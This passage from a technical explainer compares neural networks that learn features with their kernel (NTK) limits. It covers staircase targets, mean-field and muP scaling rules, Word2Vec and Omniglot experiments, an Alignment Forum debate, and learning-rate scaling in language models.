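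The learned directions also help with other tasks. Once the first layer has learned the r directions, retraining the readout to fit a new polynomial of degree p in the same directions takes only about rᵖ examples, regardless of d. In a test with a purely cubic new target, a network pretrained on about d² examples needed only a few examples of the new task to make progress, while one with little pretraining needed about d³.

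### Targets that hide their direction

This advantage requires the target to have a low-degree component that reveals the hidden direction. In the first gradient step, a component of degree k produces a signal of size about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100, that is 1 for a linear component, 0.1 for a quadratic one and 0.01 for a cubic one. With m examples, the random part of the step has size √(d/m), so detecting the signal takes about dᵏ examples. If the target has only a degree-k component, a kernel also needs about dᵏ examples, so a single gradient step does not reduce the number needed.

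Further steps may help, but only up to a point. Damian and colleagues proved a bound for algorithms that learn from noisy estimates of the correlation between the labels and some function of the input, a class that includes gradient descent on squared loss. For targets with a single component of degree p in one direction, the bound suggests that these algorithms need at least d^(p/2) examples. This number follows only heuristically from the theorem, which allows the noise to be chosen adversarially, whereas sampling noise is random.

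Abbe and colleagues describe the problem more precisely for parities. They compare two targets that depend on three hidden coordinates:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any linear method needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one, but a neural network can learn the sum from a number proportional to d. When d is very large, each neuron's weights on the hidden coordinates are effectively zero at the start of training. The gradient for the weight wᵢ is proportional to the average of the target times zᵢφ′(w·z).

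For the sum, the term z₁ pushes w₁ away from zero immediately. The slope φ′ then depends on z₁, so the term z₁z₂ pushes w₂ away from zero. Once w₁ and w₂ have both grown, z₁z₂z₃ pushes w₃ away from zero. For z₁z₂z₃ alone, the push on w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃, which is zero, so w₁ stays at zero. The other two weights stay at zero for the same reason.

Abbe and colleagues call the condition for success the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ lacks this property because its second term introduces two. They proved that the property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient except for a negligible set of coefficients. The exceptions include z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, whose symmetry keeps some weights equal when they need to differ.

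The theorem applies to wide networks with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling, trained on each example only once, and to targets with a fixed number of relevant coordinates. The sufficiency proof also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. In a simulation with d = 100 and 100 neurons, where both layers were trained together, the network learned the four terms of a longer staircase in order of increasing degree.

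### Many directions of unequal importance

Realistic tasks probably have more than a few relevant directions. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies a teacher network whose number of neurons is proportional to d. The neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular, and the readout weight vᵢ of neuron i decreases with i. The paper calculates how well the best possible learner could do with m examples, given everything about the teacher except its first-layer weights.

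That learner can recover direction i only if

(m/d)vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold set by the nonlinear function, where Δ is the variance of the label noise and ε is the learner's own test error. As the number of examples grows, the directions cross the threshold one at a time. At each crossing, the overlap between the learned and the true direction jumps abruptly from zero.

If vᵢ falls as i^(−γ) with γ above ½, the number of recoverable directions k_c grows roughly as (m/d)^(1/(2γ)), and the test error is proportional to k_c·d/m. For γ = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable directions and halves the error. Once the learner has recovered all of them, doubling the data halves the error. Many separate jumps can therefore produce a power law in the amount of data. This may also explain Vyas and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more images have better kernels,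 but nobody has tested it on those networks.

Nguyen and Barbier derived these results with heuristic methods from statistical physics, for nonlinear functions without a quadratic component, such as tanh. Simulations with d = 200 and 100 teacher neurons agreed closely with the predictions, but they started with the recoverable directions already in place. The simulations therefore confirm that the data can support a good solution, but they don't show that a learner would find it from a random start.

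Networks trained with Adam give better evidence on that point. They followed the predicted power laws with a small gap when their width was close to k_c. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student also fitted directions that the data could not determine.

### When the data already lie along the right directions

The kernel's disadvantage is greatest when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues also analysed inputs that vary more along the relevant directions than along the others. Suppose that d₀ directions matter and that the variance along them is s² times the variance along the rest. The dimension that counts for the kernel is then

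d_eff = max(d₀, d/s²),

and a degree-k component takes about d_effᵏ examples. Their simulations used d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. With equal variances, d_eff is 1,024 and a quadratic component requires on the order of a million examples. If s² is 16, d_eff is 64 and the requirement drops to about 4,000. From s² = 64 onwards, d_eff is 16, and the kernel does as well as if someone had told it which directions matter.

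Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that kernels do well on some image datasets because the labels depend mainly on low spatial frequencies (broad patches of light and dark), which also account for most of the variation in the images. To test this, they added high-frequency noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On the original images, a network with one hidden layer was about as accurate as its kernels. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

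They also replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the labels depended on the weaker high frequencies. The kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the networks, on Fashion-MNIST and, in a convolutional version of the test, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is only suggestive, because the theorem doesn't cover convolutional kernels. Still, the two kinds of noise disturb the images in opposite ways, and the kernels did worse than the networks under both.

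### Targets with no direction to find

Feature learning can be a disadvantage when the target varies smoothly in every direction. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) analysed how ReLU networks with one hidden layer learn random functions on the surface of a sphere. If the function is smooth enough, the test error falls as m^(−β) with the following exponents.

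| Input dimension d | β, NTK | β, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data reduces the kernel's error by a factor of about 320 and the feature-learning network's by about 56. For sufficiently rough functions, both errors fall at the same rate as the data grows. Petrini and colleagues derived these rates with asymptotic arguments rather than a full proof, and confirmed them numerically.

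The difference comes from sparsity. With small initial weights or slight weight decay, the neurons gather around a limited number of directions, at most proportional to the number of examples. A single-index target requires this sparsity, but a smooth function on a sphere needs neurons pointing in all directions. With only a few directions, the prediction has a kink wherever a group of ReLU neurons switches on. The kernel prediction is smoother because it averages over all directions.

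Petrini and colleagues think this also explains why fully connected networks do worse on images when they learn features. On three standard image datasets, the lazy version had the lower test error. Its predictions were also less sensitive to slight stretching or bending of an image, relative to their sensitivity to random noise of the same size. Such deformations rarely change what an image shows, so a good classifier should ignore them. This evidence is a correlation. The feature-learning networks did have the advantage of learning to ignore uninformative pixels at the edges.

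In modern convolutional networks, by contrast, training makes predictions more stable under these deformations. Petrini and colleagues leave open why learning sparse features helps these networks. They also point out that most proofs of the benefits of feature learning concern fully connected networks, where feature learning can be a drawback in practice.

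## Word embeddings in the two infinite-width limits

In the NTK limit, an infinitely wide network can't learn a hidden direction in the data because its neurons' weights hardly change during training. Infinite width alone doesn't cause this, since several research groups in 2018 described an infinitely wide network in which every neuron's weights change substantially. Yang and Hu later worked out which scaling rules lead to each kind of limit and compared the two kinds on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network.

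### Dividing the output by n

Take a network with one hidden layer and divide its output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)].

The output is now the average contribution of a neuron. For the output to rise by 1, typical neurons must change by an amount that doesn't depend on n, whereas with division by √n the average contribution only has to rise by 1/√n.

A linear network shows the difference. Suppose its input is a single number, its output starts at zero, and it has to learn to output 1 for an input of 1. Gradient descent adds a multiple of wᵢ to each aᵢ and the same multiple of aᵢ to each wᵢ. The sum aᵢ + wᵢ therefore grows by the same factor in every neuron, and the difference aᵢ − wᵢ shrinks by that factor. The growth needed to fit the example is as follows.

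| Width n | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 55% |

With division by n, the tangent kernel rises by 41% at any width, whereas with division by √n it rises by 0.005% at a width of 10,000. Division by n also makes the gradients smaller, so the learning rate has to be n times larger for training to progress at a normal speed.

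Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, described what happens to such a network at infinite width. An average doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, only on the share of them that has each setting of the weights. A density ρ over the possible settings (a, w) therefore determines the output:

f(x) = ∫ aφ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

A neuron's velocity depends on its own weights and on the network's current errors. Other neurons influence it only through those errors. This is called the mean-field limit because the neurons act like particles that interact through a field they create together. Neurons move continuously, so their density flows like a fluid. If the neurons form two groups that stay apart, the share in each group remains constant.

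Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent in a wide network stays close to this flow. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) notes that later bounds on the gap between the two do not depend on the input dimension. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach also published work on this limit in 2018, as did Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden. Chizat and Bach gave conditions under which training reaches the best possible density.

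A single factor, α, connects the mean-field and NTK limits. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019), multiplied the average over neurons by α and slowed every neuron's training by the same factor. Setting α = 1 gives the mean-field limit, and α = √n gives the NTK parametrisation. The same multiplier moved the 200-neuron student network from one regime to the other.

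The 2018 results covered networks with one hidden layer. Several groups extended them to deeper networks, but Yang and Hu point out that these versions did not use the ordinary random initialisation. Some corresponded to hidden weights of size 1/n instead of 1/√n, and with weights that small, training does not change the function a deep network computes.

### A family of scaling rules

Yang and Hu described the possible scalings of a deep network with a few exponents. The weight matrix of layer l is

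W_l = n^(−a_l) w_l,

where w_l contains the numbers that training adjusts. Their initial size is n^(−b_l), and the learning rate is ηn^(−c), where η doesn't depend on the width.

The initial network depends only on the sum a_l + b_l. But a_l also affects how fast the layer trains, because the factor n^(−a_l) appears once in the gradient and again when the change in w_l becomes a change in W_l. The effective learning rate for W_l is therefore ηn^(−c−2a_l). Adding any number θ to every a_l, subtracting θ from every b_l and subtracting 2θ from c does not change the training run.

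The table lists the exponents for the first layer, the middle layers and the readout, in that order. The mean-field rule applies to networks with one hidden layer, so it has no middle entry.

| Rule | a | b | c | Change per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/√n |
| Standard | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | 1/√n |
| Mean-field | 0, –, 1 | 0, –, 0 | −1 | independent of n |
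| μP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | independent of n |

Setting θ = −½ turns the mean-field exponents into those of μP, so the two rules are identical for one hidden layer.

A rule is stable if the activations start at a size of about 1 and neither they nor the outputs grow with the width during training. It is trivial if the output doesn't change in the infinite-width limit. For stable rules, the activations in the last hidden layer change by about n^(−q), where

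q = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min_l(2a_l + δ_l).

Here "out" refers to the readout, and δ_l is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the other hidden layers. The first minimum gives the size of the readout weights, which determines how strong a gradient reaches the hidden layers. The second picks out the hidden layer whose updates have the largest effect. For the NTK rule, q = ½ + 0 − 1 + 1 = ½. For μP, q = 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. (Yang and Hu call this exponent r, but it runs in the opposite direction to Karkada's richness r: q is ½ minus the richness.)

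### Why there is no middle ground

By the theorem, a stable, non-trivial rule gives feature learning, in which activations move, or a fixed kernel, but never both. It gives feature learning if q = 0 and a fixed kernel if q > 0. A negative q would make the activations grow without bound.

Any smooth nonlinear function is nearly straight over a short distance. If q is positive, the distance the activations move shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so the output changes at each step in proportion to the learning rate, as in gradient descent with a fixed kernel. If q is zero, the activations move far enough for the curvature to affect the output. With tanh, for example, doubling the learning rate can't keep doubling the change in an activation, because tanh stays between -1 and 1.

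The theorem rules out some natural compromises, such as extending the NTK description with higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion around the initial weights. No rule in this family has the resulting dynamics as its infinite-width limit.

It also means that a feature-learning network's outputs aren't enough to predict how it will change. Yang and Hu describe two ReLU networks that both output zero on every input. One is at the start of training, and the next step changes its output. In the other, earlier steps with a very large learning rate have switched off every neuron, so further training doesn't change it.

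In every feature-learning limit, the output starts at exactly zero and training is deterministic. Networks with different random initializations therefore learn to make the same predictions, whereas in the NTK limit their predictions differ on new inputs. In Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, Yoshua Bengio comments that differences between random initializations can therefore no longer be used to measure a model's uncertainty in the feature-learning limit.

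The theorem assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width. Other researchers had studied a simple model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime, but only after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. Yang and Hu see no contradiction, since their theorem doesn't cover such runs.

### Why the standard rule gives a kernel

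As Lee and colleagues found, the standard parametrisation needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n, and the network then approaches its linearised model. Yang and Hu illustrate the reason with a network that has two hidden layers and no nonlinear function:

h₁ = W₁x, h₂ = W₂h₁, f = W₃h₂.

Suppose only the middle matrix W₂ trains, and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent on an example changes W₂ by −ηℓ′W₃ᵀh₁ᵀ. On that same example, the activations and the output change by

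Δh₂ = −ηℓ′(h₁·h₁)W₃ᵀ and Δf = −ηℓ′(h₁·h₁)(W₃·W₃).

The entries of h₁ are about 1 in size, so h₁·h₁ is about n. The readout weights are about 1/√n in size, so W₃·W₃ is about 1. The output changes by about ηn, so η can be at most of order 1/n. At that learning rate, each activation changes by only about 1/√n.

At a width of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.0001 changes the output by about 1 and each activation by about 0.01. A learning rate of 0.01 would change each activation by about 1, which is enough for feature learning, but would change the output by about 100.

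Yang and Hu confirmed the scaling by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under the standard rule and stayed constant under μP. They stress that the conclusion about kernels concerns infinite width, so finite networks with the standard rule can still learn features.

### The maximal update parametrisation

The two formulas also suggest a remedy, which is to start the readout weights at a size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. W₃·W₃ is then about 1/n, and with a learning rate η that doesn't depend on the width, the output and each activation in h₂ both change by about η.

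The first layer needs a separate correction. W₂ acts on n activations, so the effects of its update add up over n terms. W₁ acts on the input, which has a fixed number of coordinates, and the gradient at h₁ has entries of only about 1/n. Without a correction, h₁ would hardly change, so μP multiplies the first layer's learning rate by n. For plain gradient descent, the two rules compare as follows.

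| Layer | Initial weights, standard | Initial weights, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1/n | n |
| Middle | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 |
| Readout | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

Microsoft Research explains that when a random matrix multiplies the activations, the n terms in each sum partly cancel, so the total grows only as √n. When an update multiplies the activations, the terms tend to reinforce each other, so the total grows as n. The degree to which an update points in the same direction as the activations it acts on is called update alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). A scaling rule that treats updates like random matrices underestimates their effect by a factor of √n.

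Yang and Hu define μP by the exponents in the earlier table. They proved that it is the only stable rule in the family that lets every weight matrix have as large an effect as stability allows and also lets the initial readout weights contribute to learning. Under other feature-learning rules, at least one of these contributions can vanish. For example, a hidden matrix whose updates are too small effectively stays at its random starting values. Researchers later applied μP to pretraining language models.

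### Computing the feature-learning limit

Yang and Hu calculated these limits with a method called Tensor Programs, which expresses an entire training run as a series of matrix multiplications, functions applied to each neuron, and averages over neurons. In a very wide layer, the neurons behave like independent draws from one distribution, and the method tracks how that distribution changes from step to step.

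For most networks, this calculation quickly becomes impractical. Even if the nonlinear function is a polynomial, the degree of the expressions to be averaged grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yang and Hu therefore used networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function for their experiments on real data.

In this case, a network with d input and k output coordinates starts with d + k random weight vectors of length n, and training only forms linear combinations of them. At infinite width, these vectors are perpendicular to each other, so only the coefficients of the combinations matter. The infinitely wide network is therefore equivalent to a finite one of width d + k with a particular non-random start, which is simpler to work with.

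### Word2Vec

Word2Vec, introduced in 2013, was an early example of large-scale language pretraining. It learns an embedding for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. In Yang and Hu's version, each word enters the network as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The network averages the vectors of the surrounding words, passes the result through the hidden layer and scores candidates for the missing word. In training, the candidate is the true word with probability 1/21 and otherwise a random other word, and the network learns to tell them apart.

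After training, the readout is no longer needed, and a word's embedding is its vector of hidden activations. The test consists of analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?" The model computes

h(man) − h(woman) + h(queen)

and answers with the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result. The correct answer is "king". Yang and Hu trained on two collections of Wikipedia text, text8 with a vocabulary of 71,291 words and the larger fil9 with 142,276. The table shows the percentage of analogies answered correctly.

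| Training text | μP, width 256 | μP, width 1,024 | μP, infinite width | NTK, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The finite networks improve with width and approach the performance of the feature-learning limit. The experiments used the same settings at every width, without extensive tuning. The NTK limit does no better than picking a word at random, which on text8 would be right about once in 71,000 attempts.

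The zero arises because the embeddings' random initial values outweigh what training adds. Under the NTK parametrisation, the embeddings of any two words start as independent random vectors. At a width of 10,000, their inner product is a sum of 10,000 terms with random signs, so its size is about 100. Training moves each entry by about 0.01, which changes the inner product by only about 1. This change reflects the text, but the random part is a hundred times larger, and this ratio grows with width.

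Yang and Hu also plotted the embeddings of US cities and states using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. According to Microsoft Research, cities and states separate somewhat at width 64, more clearly in the feature-learning limit, and not at all in the NTK limit.

This experiment shows the difference between the two limits clearly, but it favours feature learning. One-hot vectors contain no information about which words are similar, so all of that information has to come from training. A fixed feature map could have done better on inputs such as images, where the raw data already contain useful similarities.

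### Learning a new character from one example

The second experiment was more favourable to the kernel. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The network was given one example of each of five characters and then had to classify new drawings of them, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

Yang and Hu pretrained the networks with a simplified version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. It repeats the following steps:

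1. Draw a task with a few training examples, and take a gradient step on them.
2. Measure the adapted network's loss on other examples from the task.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update the weights from before the adaptation.

At test time, the network takes 20 gradient steps on the five examples. It keeps the pretrained readout, so pretraining can help even if the hidden layer never changes.

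| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, no nonlinear function | 41.7% |
| Gaussian-process kernel, ReLU | 47.6% |
| NTK, ReLU | 47.8% |
| μP, width 2 | 55.3% |
| μP, width 8 | 64.5% |
| μP, width 32 | 66.2% |
| μP, width 8,192 | 66.4% |
| μP, infinite width | 66.4% |

The μP networks have no nonlinear activations, so they can only compute linear functions of the image. Yet one with two hidden neurons beat the infinitely wide ReLU kernel, so learning a representation helped more than nonlinearity did on this task. The kernels almost always did best after the first of five pretraining epochs, so they gained little from longer pretraining. Beyond a width of 32, the differences between the μP networks are within the measurement error, so these results don't show that infinite width is better than moderate width.

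Both experiments used only linear networks. A follow-up, *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, avoided the computational problem by training with a form of projected gradient descent, whose limit is easier to compute. On CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, this limit outperformed normally trained finite networks, which the NTK had failed to match. The advantage of feature learning therefore extends to nonlinear networks, although the follow-up didn't compute the limit of ordinary training.

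### The argument from transfer learning

These results support a general argument against the NTK limit as a model of practical deep learning. In linear transfer, one pretrains a network, discards its readout and trains a new readout on the fixed hidden activations. The new readout's predictions depend on the activations only through the feature kernel,

F(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′)/n.

In the NTK limit, pretraining does not change F, so the new readout makes the same predictions it would have made on a random network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining is also useless in this limit if the whole network trains on the new task, or if a new deep network replaces the old readout. They call the absence of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of the theory because pretrained models such as the language model BERT do transfer well.

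The argument applies to kernels computed at random initialisation. A network could still learn features during pretraining and then behave like a kernel method with those features during fine-tuning.

The kernel limit still allows transfer in one way. A network that keeps its readout starts the new task with the function it learned on the old one. In the solution for squared loss, this function replaces f₀, and the kernel only corrects its errors on the new training examples. For example, two inputs at right angles have a similarity of 0.16 under the ReLU kernel from the earlier example. Suppose the pretrained network outputs 1 on both, and the new task provides the correct answer for the first input only.

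| Correct answer on both inputs | Output on second input, pretrained | Output on second input, from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

Pretraining helps a lot when the tasks agree, but it makes the prediction worse when the new task reverses the sign, even though both tasks depend on the same property of the input. A network that had learned this property as a feature could solve the new task by changing the sign of its readout.

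### Can combinations of neurons change?

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, brought the argument to people who study AI safety. The post used "feature" to mean something that an intermediate neuron comes to represent, such as a curve, an element of grammar or a cat. In the NTK limit, the function each neuron computes does not change during training, so a network could have a car detector only if one was there by chance at the start.

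The commenter johnswentworth questioned whether a calculation for one gradient step applies to a fully trained network. He accepted the author's reply that the original NTK paper proves the result for any number of steps, but he doubted that single neurons were the right thing to examine. Much of the work on interpreting networks studies linear combinations of activations, for example by running PCA on them, and many tiny coordinated changes could add up to a large change in a combination.

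The author answered that adding up neurons also adds up their initial activations. A sum of √n neurons might change by about 1, but it would start at about n^(1/4), which is 10 at a width of 10,000. The commenter objected that this estimate holds for random combinations, and that PCA might pick out exactly the combinations in which the changes are coordinated.

The author then conceded that some combinations of activations change by as much as the output does. For example, weighting each activation by its readout weight gives the output itself. He suspected, but had not proved, that all the combinations that change appreciably are of this kind.

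PCA is unlikely to find learned features in a very wide network close to the NTK limit. The principal components of a set of activation vectors depend only on the inner products between the vectors, and in this limit training barely changes these products relative to their size. Yang and Hu's plot of city and state embeddings tests this directly, and the NTK embeddings showed no structure. Their network had only one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, but the argument about inner products doesn't depend on this.

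The author withdrew the claim that the NTK can't do transfer learning at all and wrote instead that it "does the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". For the NTK to transfer between two tasks that both involve eyes, the eyes would have to be related to the output in the same way in both, as in the example with the reversed sign.

The commenter also had a broader reason for doubt. Kernels had come close to real networks on many tasks, and it seemed odd that networks should transfer well for reasons unrelated to their good performance on the original task. In reply, the author cited a comparison in which the gap between trained networks and their own initial kernels grew with the difficulty of the task, from 0.5% on handwritten digits to 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of the ImageNet photographs. The author also looked at a study the commenter had found on transfer with tangent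 kernels. Its researchers had trained the network in the usual way and then taken the kernel, so the features were already learned. The commenter said this moved him moderately towards the view that NTKs don't learn features.

### Features of a whole layer

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* defends a version of the commenter's position. Besides the artificial example of a network whose individual activations are uninformative, it offers a theorem and an experiment. The features it considers are properties of an entire hidden layer, namely the total distance the activation vector moves and the inner product of the activations for two inputs, not divided by the width. The theorem states that this inner product changes during training even as the width goes to infinity.

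This is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem because the two concern different quantities. The table gives the approximate size of each quantity in the last hidden layer of an NTK-parametrised network of width 10,000.

| Quantity | Used as a feature by | Size at the start | Change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of one neuron | Yang and Hu; the forum post | 1 | 0.01 |
| Inner product divided by width | Yang and Hu | 1 | 0.0001 |
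| Activations weighted by the readout | The forum commenter's best case | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the activation vector and distance moved | *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* | 100 | 1 |
| Inner product without division | *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* | 10,000 | 1 |

A change of 1 in the whole layer does change the network's output, but transfer depends on the relative change, because a new readout also receives the much larger random part. The paper's definition therefore explains how a lazy network can fit its training data, but not how pretraining such a network could help with a new task.

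The experiment fits the paper's argument less well than the theorem does. The researchers trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8 and measured the last hidden layer.

| Measurement | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

If networks are approaching the kernel limit, tripling the width should leave the distance about the same and shrink the changes in single neurons by roughly 40%. But the distance more than doubled, and the largest single change grew by 44%. These networks were therefore not approaching the kernel limit between the two widths, so the movement of their features is weak evidence about what happens in that limit.

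The paper also objects that Yang and Hu's results rely on networks without a nonlinear function. This is true of the Word2Vec experiment, but the theorem about the two kinds of limit covers deep networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU. The objection is stronger against the claim that NTK embeddings are completely random, because with ReLU neurons and two hidden layers, the embeddings of different words are correlated from the start.

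This correlation does not help with analogies. All pairs of different one-hot vectors are at right angles, and the initial kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. The expected similarity of "king" and "queen" is therefore the same as that of "king" and "cabbage". At a width of 10,000, the undivided inner products of different pairs still differ randomly by about 100, while training changes them by about 1.

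## Language-model pretraining at increasing width

The width n of a transformer is the size of the vector it carries for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In the largest GPT-3 model (2020), this vector has 12,288 entries. Developers usually train such models under the standard parametrisation, with one learning rate for all layers. In the infinite-width theory of plain gradient descent, such a model becomes a kernel method if its learning rate is at most of order 1/n, and at higher rates its outputs grow without limit.

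Language models train stably and learn features in practice, but their best learning rates fall more slowly with width than the theory allows, often in proportion to about 1/√n for width n. When the width goes from 256 to 4,096, the highest stable learning rate should fall by a factor of 16, but the best one falls by a factor of only about 4. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces this discrepancy to the loss function.

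### Why cross-entropy tolerates diverging outputs

A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is p − y, where p is the token's probability and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This derivative lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits are. With squared loss, the derivative is f − y, where f is the output, so it grows with the output.

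In the earlier example, with width 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the output by about 100 times the derivative of the loss. With squared loss, an error of −1 becomes 99 after one step and −9,801 after two, even if the tangent kernel stays the same. With cross-entropy, the derivative can't exceed 1 in size, so each step moves the logits by at most about 100. The logits become huge, but the signal that reaches the hidden layers has a normal size, and each hidden activation changes by about 1.

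Haas and colleagues proved that cross-entropy gives three ranges of learning rates for fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. The table shows the approximate changes in the first step at a width of 10,000.

| Learning rate | Change in logits | Change per hidden activation | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
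| 0.0001 (1/n) | 1 | 0.01 | stable, kernel | stable, kernel |
| 0.001 (n^(−3/4)) | 10 | 0.1 | stable | unstable |
| 0.01 (1/√n) | 100 | 1 | stable, learns features | unstable |
| 0.1 (n^(−1/4)) | 1,000 | 10 | unstable | unstable |

Haas and colleagues call the range of learning rates from 1/n to 1/√n "controlled divergence". Hidden activations change by an amount independent of width only at the upper end of this range. Above it, the activations grow with width, and the softmax can't prevent this because it acts only on the output. Squared loss has no such range, because training becomes unstable as soon as the outputs diverge.

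Even at the upper end, the standard parametrisation does not train every layer well, because the first layer's activations change by only about 1/n, or 0.0001 in the example. The diverging logits make a very wide network's prediction on a training example almost certain after a single step. Haas and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why neural networks are overconfident.

They tested the effect of the loss function by training eight-layer networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Under μP, the outputs don't diverge with either loss, so the choice of loss should matter less than under the standard parametrisation. The accuracy gap between the two losses was indeed smaller under μP.

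They also ruled out an explanation based on finite width alone. In a finite network, a learning rate that is slightly too high can raise the loss for a few steps and push the weights into a flatter region, where the same rate is stable. In a simple linear model with squared loss, this "catapult" effect did not remove the 1/n limit under the standard parametrisation.

### Language models trained with Adam

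Haas and colleagues then trained GPT-style transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. With stochastic gradient descent, the highest stable learning rate and the best learning rate both fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width, as predicted.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, even if its gradient is tiny. When n such movements reinforce each other, an activation changes by about ηn. A learning rate of 1/n is therefore enough for feature learning in the hidden layers at any width. The theory predicts kernel behaviour at this learning rate for plain gradient descent, but not for Adam. The logits still diverge as n grows, because n readout weights of size 1/√n turn coordinated activation changes of size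 1 into a change of about √n.

With AdamW, the best learning rate for the transformers fell roughly as 1/√n, which is slower than the 1/n that the hidden layers seem to require. Haas and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size and then multiplies each by a trainable number. These numbers behave like first-layer weights and benefit from a larger learning rate. Removing them moved the scaling closer to 1/n, which is good evidence that they affect the best learning rate. However, the proof about controlled divergence doesn't cover transformers trained with AdamW.

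### Tuning a small model for a large one

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI (2022) extended μP to Adam and showed that the best learning rate under μP stays almost the same as a model gets wider. Developers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one, which is called learning-rate transfer.

For Adam, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden matrices proportional to 1/n. It also changes attention, in which a transformer compares tokens by taking inner products of vectors with d entries. At the start of training these vectors are unrelated, so their inner product is about √d in size, but training makes them correlated, and the product can grow to about d. μP therefore divides the product by d instead of the usual √d.

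Under the standard parametrisation, all layers share a single learning rate, although different layers require different rates. *Tensor Programs V* measured a transformer over its first four Adam steps and found that the changes in the logits and attention scores grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. Lowering the learning rate to control the logits would leave the embeddings almost untrained. This explains why a transformer of width 8,192 did better under μP even after the researchers had tuned the standard version's learning rate.

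The largest test used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned its settings on a version with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, which took 7% of the compute used to pretrain the large model. The table compares the result with models that used GPT-3's original settings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the best continuation of a text.

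| Test | 6.7B, μP | 6.7B, original settings | 13B, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

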